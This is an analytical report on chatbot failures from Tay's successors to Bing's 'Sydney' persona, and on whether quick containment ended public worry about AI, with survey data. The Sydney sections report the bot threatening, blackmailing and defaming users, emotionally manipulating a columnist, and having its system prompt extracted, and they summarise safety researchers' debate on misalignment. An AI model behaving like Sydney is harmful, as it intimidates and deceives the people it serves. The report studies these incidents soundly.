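In early August 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent removed XiaoIce, the Microsoft chatbot that preceded Tay, from its messaging service QQ, along with BabyQ, a bot from the Beijing firm Turing Robot. A user had asked BabyQ whether it loved the Communist Party, and it had answered no. XiaoIce had told another user that its "China dream" was to go to America. Screenshots of these answers spread on Chinese social media.

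Tencent said that outside companies supplied the bots and that it was adjusting the service. It did not say whether anyone had complained. The date of the first screenshots is also uncertain, so containment probably took days, but the exact time is unknown. Afterwards the bots changed the subject when people raised politically sensitive topics. XiaoIce remained available on other platforms, and Microsoft turned the business into a separate company in 2020.

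These answers insulted no group and would hardly have been news in most other countries. They counted as a failure because the Chinese authorities restrict what companies can publish. Tencent's speed therefore reflects its position under the government more than public worry over AI, so the case is a poor test of whether quick containment calms people.

### Lee Luda and the private messages

The South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, also written Iruda, on Facebook Messenger in late December 2020. The bot had the persona of a 20-year-old college student and attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. In early January 2021 users complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Scatter Lab suspended the service on 11 January, within about a week of the first widely reported complaints.

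After the bot went offline, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, opened an investigation on 12 January, and its staff visited Scatter Lab's office. Former users of another of the company's apps prepared a lawsuit and demanded that it destroy their messages. Scatter Lab maintained that the way it had obtained consent raised "no legal issue", Asia Economy reported. On 13 January, civic groups called for strict punishment. They also wanted binding law for AI in general, because they thought ethical conduct should not depend on companies' goodwill.

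On 28 April the commission ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. This included a surcharge of 55.5 million won and fines of 47.8 million won, according to Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. It was the first time the commission had penalised an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data.

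The violations that Future of Privacy Forum and Jo describe all concern data. Users of two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, had given the apps their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. The company trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion of these messages from some 600,000 people without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It had also collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. It had posted 1,431 messages containing first names and places to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nothing in either account suggests that the commission penalised Scatter Lab for what the bot had said about minorities.

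But the data and the speech were not entirely separate, because Lee Luda replied by choosing a message from a database of about 100 million that Scatter Lab had taken from women in their twenties. Strangers were reading sentences that real women had once sent in private. The apps' privacy policies mentioned "new service development" and treated logging in as agreement, but the commission doubted that users had thereby agreed to a service that could show their conversations to other people (Park, 2021, *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA*).

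The offensive remarks caused the outcry, and press reports about the bot prompted the investigation, but the penalty was for Scatter Lab's handling of private messages. The company had begun using them for Lee Luda in February 2020 and had been posting material on GitHub since October 2019, long before the bot insulted anyone. It would have broken the same rules even if Lee Luda had never said anything offensive, although the commission might never have investigated. Suspending the bot stopped the remarks but could not undo the use of the messages.

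The penalty was small, roughly 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages the company had used. The civil case may cost it more. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *South Korea* that on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users who had sued, rejecting Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that the training counted as scientific research. The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person, and Scatter Lab appealed, as Wooyoung Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. The company had already released a new version of Lee Luda in 2022.

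Tay and Lee Luda both made offensive remarks about minorities, and their operators stopped both quickly, yet only Lee Luda led to legal consequences that were still unfolding more than four years later. Quick containment was therefore not enough to end an episode. The most important difference seems to be that Scatter Lab, Lee Luda's operator, had wronged a large, identifiable group of people under an existing law, while the people Tay insulted had no comparable claim. This fits the idea that harmless-looking failures fade because nobody has a recognised injury, but it also shows how much depends on which injuries the law recognises, since Lee Luda's remarks hurt people too and led to no known penalty.

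The case is weaker evidence of lasting concern about AI itself, since the commission's chairperson, Yoon Jong-in, and Park, a lawyer, were both concerned with data protection. Yoon hoped the decision would guide AI companies in handling personal data, and the commission planned a privacy checklist for them. Park worried about the burden on firms that need huge amounts of text, because finding and removing every personal detail is very difficult in practice. Later accounts often mix the privacy penalty with the bot's offensive remarks, so a reader could easily conclude that South Korea fined the company for a racist bot. The AI Incident Database files Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) under an incident named for the remarks, and the trade publication Verdict reported the privacy penalty while calling Lee Luda a "racist dating chatbot".

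### BlenderBot 3 and Galactica

In August 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, kept a misbehaving chatbot online instead of withdrawing it. Meta had released BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August as a research demonstration, and made users acknowledge that the bot might say untrue or offensive things. Within days the bot had told journalists that Facebook exploited people for money, repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and claimed that Donald Trump had won the 2020 presidential election. Meta called the offensive replies painful to see but kept the demonstration running because it wanted the conversations for research. It reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages (fewer than 300) as inappropriate.

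BlenderBot 3 stayed online, yet it doesn't seem to have worried people more than Tay did. That is some evidence that quick containment wasn't what kept people calm about Tay. Much of the coverage was about how funny it was that the bot disparaged its own maker, and no law or penalty is known to have followed. The comparison is imperfect, since Meta had warned its users and the conversations were private until somebody posted a screenshot. Still, it suggests that people can forget a chatbot's vile remarks even if it stays online.

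Three months later Meta acted much faster and was criticised more harshly. On 15 November 2022 it opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other texts. Galactica could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles, but it also attributed made-up papers to real scientists, and users got it to write a history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, and called it dangerous. Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November but left the model available for download. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have some fun by "casually misusing it".

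The scientists who objected worried that in their own field a fluent fake could mislead readers and harm the person whose name was on it. They had reason to take Galactica more seriously than a rude chatbot, and its quick closure did not convince them it had been harmless. It is hard to tell whether that worry lasted, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. ChatGPT also invented references and soon had far more users than Galactica ever did, so later concern about fabricated science could have come from either system.

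## Bing Chat's hostile Sydney persona in February 2023 and how it was received

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the bot allegedly answered, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020. The complaint went almost unnoticed for three months. Ben Schmidt of the mapping firm Nomic, who spotted it in February, remarked that Microsoft's service representative had "no idea what's going on".

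### From launch to limits in ten days

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Its chat feature ran on a language model from OpenAI and could search the web during a conversation. Only people admitted from a waiting list could use it. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got the bot to reveal its system prompt, and on 9 February Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, posted a similar list of rules on Twitter. The rules described the bot as the chat mode of Bing search and barred it from disclosing its alias, Sydney. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that the prompt was genuine.

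That day von Hagen asked the bot what it knew about him. It recited personal details from the web and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. In another reply, which he tweeted, it told him its rules were "more important than not harming you".

People were also sharing screenshots of an argument about the second *Avatar* film. A user had asked where it was showing nearby. The bot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus and concluded, "You have not been a good user." The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected this exchange and others in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). He was not certain that every screenshot was real, but he thought their shared quirks would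 be hard for a person to fake.

On 15 February the bot compared an Associated Press (AP) reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* recounts that the bot had first complained about the AP's coverage of its mistakes. A day later Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, posted a screen recording in which the bot told him, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". Lazar joked in the tweet, which My Modern Met reproduced, that the bot wanted to kill him for exposing its plans to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who had just published his own conversation with it.

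The bot had no memory of earlier conversations, but it seemed to hold grudges, probably because it could search the web. When someone typed a name or mentioned a news story, the bot could look it up, and the results became part of the text from which it predicted its next reply. If the results included a tweet exposing its rules or an article about its errors, the bot could quarrel with the user about it. New reports about Sydney could therefore turn up in later conversations, which had not been possible with a bot that drew only on its training data and its users' messages.

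Roose talked with the bot for about two hours on the evening of 14 February. A week earlier he had written that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), he admitted that he had pushed the bot out of its comfort zone to see what it would say. It told him it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive, and it talked about hacking computers and spreading misinformation. After about an hour it said its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It then spent much of the second hour insisting that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and links, then went back to declaring its love.

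The two halves of the conversation are different kinds of evidence, because Roose had asked for the dark fantasies but not for the declarations of love, and he tried to change the subject when the bot made them. Before the bot wrote that it wanted to be alive, it warned him that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment". The *Times* published his column and a transcript on 16 February and put the story on its front page. The headline over the transcript quoted "I Want to Be Alive" without the caveat.

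Bing had a safety filter, but it seems to have checked text for plainly dangerous content only after it had appeared on the screen. When the bot wrote that it would want to engineer a deadly virus or obtain nuclear access codes, the message vanished and a generic error replaced it. The threats against Lazar also vanished, and the AP saw a toxic answer disappear within seconds, followed by a "fun fact" about a breakfast cereal mascot. The filter did not remove the bot's unwanted declarations of love to Roose or many of its insults.

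On 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and the hostile behaviour largely stopped. Mainstream outlets had been reporting the problem since at least 14 February, when *Fortune* published Pringle's (2023) *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. Containment came three days after that article and 86 days after Gupta's complaint, although Gupta may have been talking to an older model.

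### Microsoft's explanation and the limits

Microsoft first explained the behaviour on the night of 15 February, in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on what it had learned from the first week. Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into answers that did not fit "our designed tone". It named two likely causes. Very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied users' tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would not run into it.

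The explanation is plausible, since each reply depends on everything said so far. Once a conversation contains an argument, another angry reply becomes likely, and each one makes the next more likely. Clearing the conversation removes that text, so a limit on conversation length can interrupt the escalation without changing the model.

But chat length cannot be the whole cause. The AP found that the bot responded defensively after only a handful of questions about its past mistakes. Long chats were not that rare either. Microsoft told Prakash (2023, *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*) that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, and it later said that about 1% had 50 or more. Between about 1% and 10% of conversations therefore reached 15 questions, depending on whether Microsoft counted the bot's replies as messages. Most of these presumably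 stayed polite. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, spoke of "a handful of examples" when the bot had a million testers, but he gave no count.

Mehdi and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, also said that Microsoft could only have discovered such behaviour by letting the public use the bot. Gupta's complaint makes this hard to accept. A reply to Hubinger's post quoted tweets by Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive working on Bing, in which he said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Either Gupta's forum complaint never reached his team or he did not count it. The same thread quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch about releasing the model without more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses".

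On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing to five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Microsoft said Bing cleared the old conversation "so the model won't get confused". Bing also stopped discussing itself, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, and a new system prompt included an instruction to end conversations in which it disagreed with the user.

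The cut-off was crude. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings*, a reporter thanked the bot for being cheerful. Bing then suggested several follow-up questions, including "How do you feel about being a search engine?" When the reporter clicked on that one, Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. Mentioning "Sydney" had the same effect.

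Within a week, Microsoft loosened the cap to six turns per session and 60 per day, and it eventually raised the session limit to 30 turns. By 22 February it was also bringing the new Bing to smartphones. Fortune (2023) reported that day that the company had dealt with the emotional language mostly by making conversations shorter. Microsoft probably would not have expanded access within days of the failure if it had thought the remaining risk was serious.

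The measures removed long conversations and most talk about the bot itself, along with some useful functions. Bing no longer created questionnaires, for example (Windows Latest, 2023). The measures did not remove whatever in the model had produced Sydney. Microsoft's notice did not mention retraining, and some users could still bring the persona back after the limits took effect. Bing also still made factual errors. In *Microsoft Has "Lobotomized" Its Rebellious Bing AI*, Tangermann reported that Bing, when asked, wrongly said the James Webb telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, a mistake that Google's chatbot Bard had already made in public.

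### What the 71% approval figure measured

In the blog post admitting the problem, Microsoft also said that feedback on the new Bing's answers had been "mostly positive", with 71% of users giving them a thumbs up. O'Brien reported the company's claim that most users had responded positively to the new Bing, and he also described the insults his own agency had received.

The 71% figure is weak evidence of how people received Sydney. It covered "AI-powered answers", which Microsoft's post listed separately from the chat feature. For chat, Microsoft reported only a "healthy engagement", so the 71% may not have included the hostile conversations. It is also unclear whether the percentage refers to users or to ratings. Either way, it came from early adopters who had joined a waiting list and chosen to click a button, which they could do because an answer was useful or because they found an argument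 with a search engine funny.

The press reports had the opposite weakness, because journalists published the most extreme conversations they could find or produce and could not say how common these were. A bot could please 71% of its users and still threaten one in ten thousand. Readers needed to know the share of conversations that turned hostile, but Microsoft did not give it. Meta had at least published the proportion of BlenderBot 3's messages that users flagged as inappropriate.

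TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft's Business* took the 71% as a sign that probably only a minority of interactions involved errors or insults, and claimed that Microsoft was celebrating. One employee told the site it was a win that people were writing about Bing at all, especially since the general tone was "not negative". Downloads of the Bing app had risen from just over 10,000 a day to more than 267,000 on one Saturday. But that was apparently 11 February, before the best-known outbursts, and Microsoft was encouraging people on the waiting list to download the app. The increase shows interest in the launch, but it can't show that Sydney's behaviour attracted customers.

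### Jokes, unease and alarm

As with Tay, people began joking about Bing while the bot was still misbehaving. On 15 February the programmer Willison (2023), in *Bing*, called it possibly one of the most "hilariously inappropriate" applications of AI so far. The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar*, reported that plenty of people were enjoying watching Bing "go wild". Studio Dirt reproduced a joke that Google was for people who just wanted answers, while Bing was for people who wanted a superior intelligence to put them in their place. Dazed excused the outbursts as the stress of a first week in a new job.

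Much of this humour depended on the quarrels being trivial. A search engine's angry replies about the date of a film are absurd in a way that Holocaust denial isn't. Some people who shared the jokes also had serious objections. The day after his post, Willison quoted the journalist Benj Edwards, who thought it "deeply manipulative" to give people the impression that Bing had feelings.

The reporters who had talked to the bot were less amused. Roose had trouble sleeping after his conversation. He had thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models, but now worried that the models would learn to persuade people to do harmful things. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called his encounter with Sydney the most "mind-blowing computer experience of my life". In *Open the Pod Bay Doors, Hal*, the law professor Dorf (2023), who had only read Roose's transcript,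 called it "fascinating and deeply disturbing".

Roose and O'Brien both knew that they were talking to a program that predicts words, but this evidently didn't prevent their unease. "You could sort of intellectualize the basics of how it works", O'Brien told NPR in a story WHYY published as *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), but he still found its hostility deeply unsettling. Both were also healthy adults who chose to continue the conversation for their work. Nobody seems to have studied how a lonely or distressed user would have reacted to the same messages.

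TIME objected in its headline to the laughter and interviewed people who saw the bot as a sign of worse to come. Von Hagen did not feel at risk from Bing itself, because its abilities were limited, but told the magazine, "I'm scared in the long term." Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot". He compared the training that makes chatbots polite to a smiley-face mask that stays on until someone pushes the system too far. He thought Bing was the type of system that would "become existentially dangerous" as it grew more capable. Von Hagen nevertheless told TheWrap that he had used Bing a lot every day since it threatened him.

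Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was more concerned with what the bot could already do, telling O'Brien that it defamed people and could leave users deeply disturbed. He thought it was disingenuous of Microsoft to treat these failures as a matter of tone. Because ChatGPT rarely insulted anyone, he found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had, as he saw it, removed the safeguards. He acknowledged in the NPR story that a company might lose out to competitors if it tried to anticipate every possible conversation, but he still thought the release was irresponsible.

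The public had several days to react to Bing's Sydney persona before Microsoft imposed limits on 17 February, so reactions before and after can be compared, which was not possible with Tay. If quick containment calms people, the unease should have begun to fade after that date, but the coverage shows little sign of this. On 21 February The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild and Why AI Could Be the Story* (2023) likened the new chatbots to "the discovery of an alien intelligence", and GBH (2023) was still carrying the NPR story, which described the limits, on 2 March. However, no one is known to have compared the tone of the coverage before and after the limits, and a few articles cannot show what readers felt.

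### "Autocomplete tools"

Some writers thought the alarm rested on a misunderstanding. Researchers test animals for self-awareness by seeing whether they recognise their own reflection, and the Verge journalist James Vincent argued that people were failing a similar test with chatbots. *Introducing the AI Mirror Test, which very smart people keep failing* (Roblog, 2023) quotes his argument that chatbots reflect human writing, including our stories about superintelligent machines, but people were convinced they had spotted "another form of life". *The AI Mirror Test* (Jerz, 2023) also quotes him calling chatbots "autocomplete tools" and saying that mimicking speech does not make a computer sentient.

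This is a good argument against believing that Sydney was in love. Roose accepted it, suggesting that the model might have drawn on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. But it doesn't address Narayanan's concern, because predicted text can still accuse a real person of murder. It also doesn't address fears about what a similar model might do with more power. The dismissal may have looked stronger than it was because much of the public discussion mixed up whether Bing had feelings with whether it was safe.

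### Protests against the limits

After Microsoft imposed the limits, some users complained that it had gone too far. A Reddit user quoted by Tangermann wrote that "of course MS lobotomized her" after the bad press. Jacob Aron, an editor at *New Scientist*, said Microsoft had restricted Bing "to the point of being useless". Developers complained that they could not work through a coding problem in five turns. TechRadar's *Microsoft's tinkering with ChatGPT-powered Bing is doing more harm than good* also criticised the changes.

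Most of the complaints that Tangermann quoted were about a product that had become worse, although the word "lobotomized" suggests sympathy for Sydney, and a few users did believe that the bot was sentient. Sydney also drew sympathy elsewhere. In a conversation with Bing published by UnHerd, the novelist Gaitskill told it that some readers had found Roose, rather than Sydney, creepy because he was pushy. Tay's defenders had also objected to its removal, but many may have been joking. Bing's users had a practical reason to see the containment as the problem, because they had lost something they wanted to use.

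### What AI safety researchers thought it proved

Hubinger's post started a more technical argument. He was surprised at how poorly Bing seemed to have been fine-tuned, that is, trained further after learning to predict text. Several of its failures looked new or worse than ChatGPT's. His "scary hypothesis" was that Bing ran on a larger model and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. He had co-authored a paper that gave some evidence for the second claim. If he was right, the industry could expect more trouble with each new generation of models.

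The writer Gwern Branwen offered a different explanation in the replies. He guessed that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had rushed into service with fine-tuning on sample dialogues, skipping the training in which human raters reward good answers. Microsoft announced in March 2023 that the new Bing ran on GPT-4. Gwern thought the *Wall Street Journal* report of OpenAI's warning confirmed the rest. The warning fits his account but does not specify which training was missing.

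Another reply found Gwern's theory reassuring, because if Microsoft had skipped the rater-based training, Sydney was no evidence that this training fails on larger models. Gwern was not reassured, because users had already found many ways around ChatGPT's safeguards. Others questioned how well Hubinger's paper applied to Sydney. One pointed out that the larger models in the paper expressed more desire for power and self-preservation while playing the character of an assistant, so the finding might be more about the character than the model. Another noted that large models in the same paper tended to flatter users, whereas Sydney argued with them.

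One reader also complained that threats were heavily over-represented in Hubinger's list, since Bing's most common failure was probably inventing sources. Someone replied that threatening customers was far more serious for Microsoft than giving them a false citation. Both points are sound. The list gave examples of what the bot could produce and was not a representative sample.

People disagreed most sharply over whether Sydney had aims of its own. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* (2023), another forum post, described itself as "mostly speculative" and deliberately took an alarmed view while others stayed calm. It argued that nobody at Microsoft had designed the naive, emotional character, and that such a character would be an excellent front for a skilled manipulator. It also took the cap on conversation length as a bad sign, arguing that Microsoft would not have needed one if it had known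 how to fix the behaviour.

The main reply distinguished the model from the character. A language model can write dialogue for a jealous lover without being one, and users could still get Bing to play quite different roles. The commenter expected that a model pursuing a goal of its own would have behaved very differently and far worse. On this view, Sydney was a character that careless fine-tuning had happened to produce. It was reason to think less of Microsoft's and OpenAI's caution, but it revealed little about AI that close observers hadn't already expected.

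In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky, who had been writing about catastrophic risks from AI, thought Bing was probably "acting out a kind of story it's seen before" and posed no threat of catastrophe itself. He found Gwern's explanation plausible and expected a fix to be straightforward. But it disturbed him that companies were racing to build ever more powerful systems when everyone, himself included, had to guess why one of them was threatening people. He also expected Bing to act less strangely over time and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance".

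His argument is the strongest because it does not depend on which explanation was right. Even if the cause was a skipped training step, Microsoft had still released the bot to the public after a warning. The evidence that Sydney had goals was much weaker, since all of it came from text that a model could produce by imitating fiction.

Leahy's "warning shot" also drew an objection from a later commenter in the replies to Hubinger, who argued that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact", because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet. People who already feared AI could see Sydney as a warning, while others saw a minor bug that Microsoft had patched, and neither group had to change its mind. That would help to explain why Leahy could see evidence of a looming catastrophe in the same screenshots that TheWrap saw as a marketing success.

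### How Bing differed from Tay

Bing immediately reminded many people of Tay. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, Microsoft had "picked up Tay's shovel". Earlier that month, on a podcast that Roose co-hosts, Scott had called Tay a catalysing event that made Microsoft work to avoid similar mistakes. The company succeeded in one respect, since Bing did not become known for racism. However, Al-Sibai (2023) noted in *Last Time Microsoft Released an AI, It Lost Control* that Bing had produced lists of ethnic slurs.

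Microsoft had blamed Tay's failure on a coordinated attack, and much of the press had agreed. It could not blame trolls for Sydney, because there was no campaign like the one on 4chan. It still said that users had "prompted" or "provoked" the bot, which was true of Roose to some extent, but the person in the *Avatar* argument had only wanted to see a film, and von Hagen had asked what the bot knew about him. The idea that people did not worry about AI because they blamed trolls therefore cannot explain much of the reaction to Sydney.

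Microsoft also left Bing online, which surprised people who remembered Tay. One commenter on the "fire alarm" post had been sure that the company would take the bot down within 24 hours of von Hagen's exchange. Al-Sibai suspected that Microsoft would have done so if it had been less eager to enter the AI market. Tay was an experiment that Microsoft could easily give up, but Bing was central to its attempt to compete with Google in search. Bing's chats were also private, so the public saw hostile replies only when somebody posted them, whereas Tay had posted its abuse publicly.

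Perhaps the largest difference was the bots' subject matter. Tay repeated hatred that readers knew from people, so it was natural to treat the episode as a story about people. Sydney wrote about itself, objecting to its rules, defending itself against critics and talking about wanting to be free, which made it much more like the machines of science fiction. O'Brien added that the models behind Bing were far more advanced than Tay, and so both more useful and potentially more dangerous.

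If people had laughed at Tay because it was too weak to fear, a more capable bot should have alarmed them more. Sydney does seem to have caused more alarm, at least among journalists and AI researchers. But ChatGPT had already made AI a major news story, so greater attention may explain part of the difference. Even those who were alarmed did not think Bing could do much by itself. Roose told his readers that it could only talk about hacking and propaganda, not carry them out, and Leahy said it was no reason to head for the nearest bunker immediately.

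## Whether Sydney left lasting concern about AI

Americans became much more worried about AI in the year of Sydney. The clearest evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation in Washington, which has asked a panel of US adults about AI since 2021. Its question asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel overall. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, the reverse, or both in equal measure. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series, in percentages:

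| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 survey worded the question a little differently, but the surveys before and after Sydney used identical wording. Pew Research Center (2023) surveyed 11,004 adults in December 2022, and Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) surveyed 11,201 the next summer. With samples that large, a 14-point rise is far too big to be chance.

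The 2023 survey ended eleven days before the threshold for lasting concern, which is six months after Microsoft limited Bing's conversations. The later surveys came well after that threshold, and concern has hardly changed in them. The latest covered 3,488 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so the small changes since 2023 may be sampling error. Pew finished that survey before the public learned, in July 2026, that AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems.

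Greater awareness of AI does not by itself explain the rise in concern in 2023. The share of people who had heard a lot about AI grew by 7 points, to 33%. But in December 2022, people who had heard a lot were less concerned than those who had heard only a little (31% against 39%), so growth in the first group should, if anything, have lowered overall concern. Instead, concern rose within both groups, by 16 points among people who had heard a lot and by 19 points among those who had heard a little. This suggests that what people were hearing had changed. Sydney was part of what they heard, but Pew Research Center did not ask respondents why they were worried.

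### The weeks around Roose's column

Pew's two surveys were more than seven months apart, so they can't isolate Sydney's effect. That would take two polls asking the same question, one in early February 2023 and one a few weeks later. No such pair is known for general worry about AI. YouGov (2023) polled 1,000 Americans about ChatGPT and AI-written text from 24 to 27 January, but its earliest American poll on whether AI might wipe out humanity dates from April.

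Morning Consult, another polling company, came closest. It surveyed 2,205 US adults from 17 February, the day after Roose's column appeared and the day Microsoft imposed its limits, to 19 February. *AI-Powered Search Engines Driving Concerns Over Accuracy, Bias* reported that 63% worried that AI would encourage harmful behaviour, and nearly two in three were concerned that AI applications could learn to function independently of humans. The article described Bing's threats as "unlikely to comfort users". But there are no earlier figures to compare these with, and the most common worry was the privacy of personal data, which concerned three in four respondents.

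Many Americans had probably not heard of Sydney when Morning Consult published *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* on 9 March 2023. *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* reported that only half of adults had seen, read or heard at least something about AI chatbots. It also warned that doubts about whether companies were developing AI responsibly "could certainly swell" because of Bing's early conversations.

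A month later, trust had risen instead, even though newspapers had only weeks earlier described a chatbot urging a married man to leave his wife. Morning Consult's *Companies Developing Artificial Intelligence Are Scoring Early Wins With Consumers* (2023) reported that the share of Americans who completely or mostly trusted AI search to give unbiased results had risen from 27% to 35%. Trust in companies to develop AI responsibly had also risen by 8 points, and interest in AI for therapy and life coaching was up 10 points, to 40%.

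Trust may have increased because people were getting used to chatbots and had never cared much about Sydney. Or Sydney may have lowered trust by 17 February, and trust recovered once Microsoft had acted, which would fit the idea that quick containment calms people. Without a measurement of trust from early February, nobody can tell which happened. Even as trust grew, about two in three respondents remained concerned about the accuracy of AI search, and 69% about misinformation, almost the same as a month before.

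### A poll that asked about Bing

One published poll included a question about Bing's chatbot itself. Morning Consult ran the poll on 15 and 16 March 2023 for NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies. The 597 respondents were business decision-makers, IT decision-makers and other IT professionals, so they do not represent the public. NetChoice (2023) asked them which of several kinds of experience with the chatbot they had seen, read or heard about.

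A quarter of respondents had heard about "strange or creepy responses" and 30% about the bot's multiple "personalities", while 53% had heard about faster responses and 52% about a positive search experience. As many had heard about the limits as about the creepy responses (25%), but the published results do not show whether they were the same people.

People who work with technology were probably more likely than most to follow the story, but a month later only a minority recalled its strangest part. The same survey asked how they felt about Microsoft's plan to put AI into its office software. Optimism was the most common answer, at 55%, while 18% were concerned. The survey's sponsor had an interest in the technology industry. The survey also did not compare people who had heard about Sydney with people who hadn't, so it cannot show whether the news changed anyone's opinion of Microsoft.

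Social media show little sign of a turn against AI either. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) tracked the average tone of tweets about AI each week into early 2023. The number of people posting about AI grew rapidly after ChatGPT's release. Sentiment rose sharply in early 2023, but the study attributed this mainly to a flood of cryptocurrency promotion and found no abrupt change on other topics. A weekly average can hide a real shift, however, because a few thousand frightened tweets among so many on other subjects would barely change it.

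### What else happened in 2023

By the time Pew asked its question again, Americans had many other reasons to worry about AI. ChatGPT had passed 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March, and on 22 March the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause of at least six months. In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Leading researchers and the heads of AI companies signed it.

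The pause letter gives little support to the idea that Sydney started this sequence. Its text mentions neither Bing nor Sydney. The pause it proposed covered only laboratories' training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model the new Bing already ran on, so it would not have affected Sydney. At least one prominent signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, cited Sydney later that year, but there is no sign that it was why he or most of the others signed.

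YouGov began asking Americans about extinction just after the letter. The question in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) ends "will cause the end of the human race on Earth?" On 3 April, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all. The poll had first asked about a pause and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people into that answer. To check, YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April with the questions in a different order, and again found 46%.

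These polls show that fear of AI was widespread seven weeks after Sydney, but not that it had grown. In the second poll, AI ranked fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. People who used AI tools at least somewhat often were more concerned than people who never did (63% against 37%), so the worry extended beyond people who knew chatbots only from alarming headlines. Age may explain part of the gap, because younger adults were also much more worried.

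When YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, the total was 43%. It had fallen to 37% by March 2025 and was back at 43% that June (YouGov, 2025). Sydney may have contributed to this worry, but the worry did not rise steadily over this period.

In Britain, YouGov asked people before and after Sydney to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. Robots or AI were named by 5% in 2016, the year of Tay, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. No other cause was named more often at the end of those last 15 months than at the start. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) linked the jump to ChatGPT and the extinction statement, and did not mention Sydney. Respondents were not asked about that link, but YouGov's interpretation is reasonable because the survey came just after the statement had made the news.

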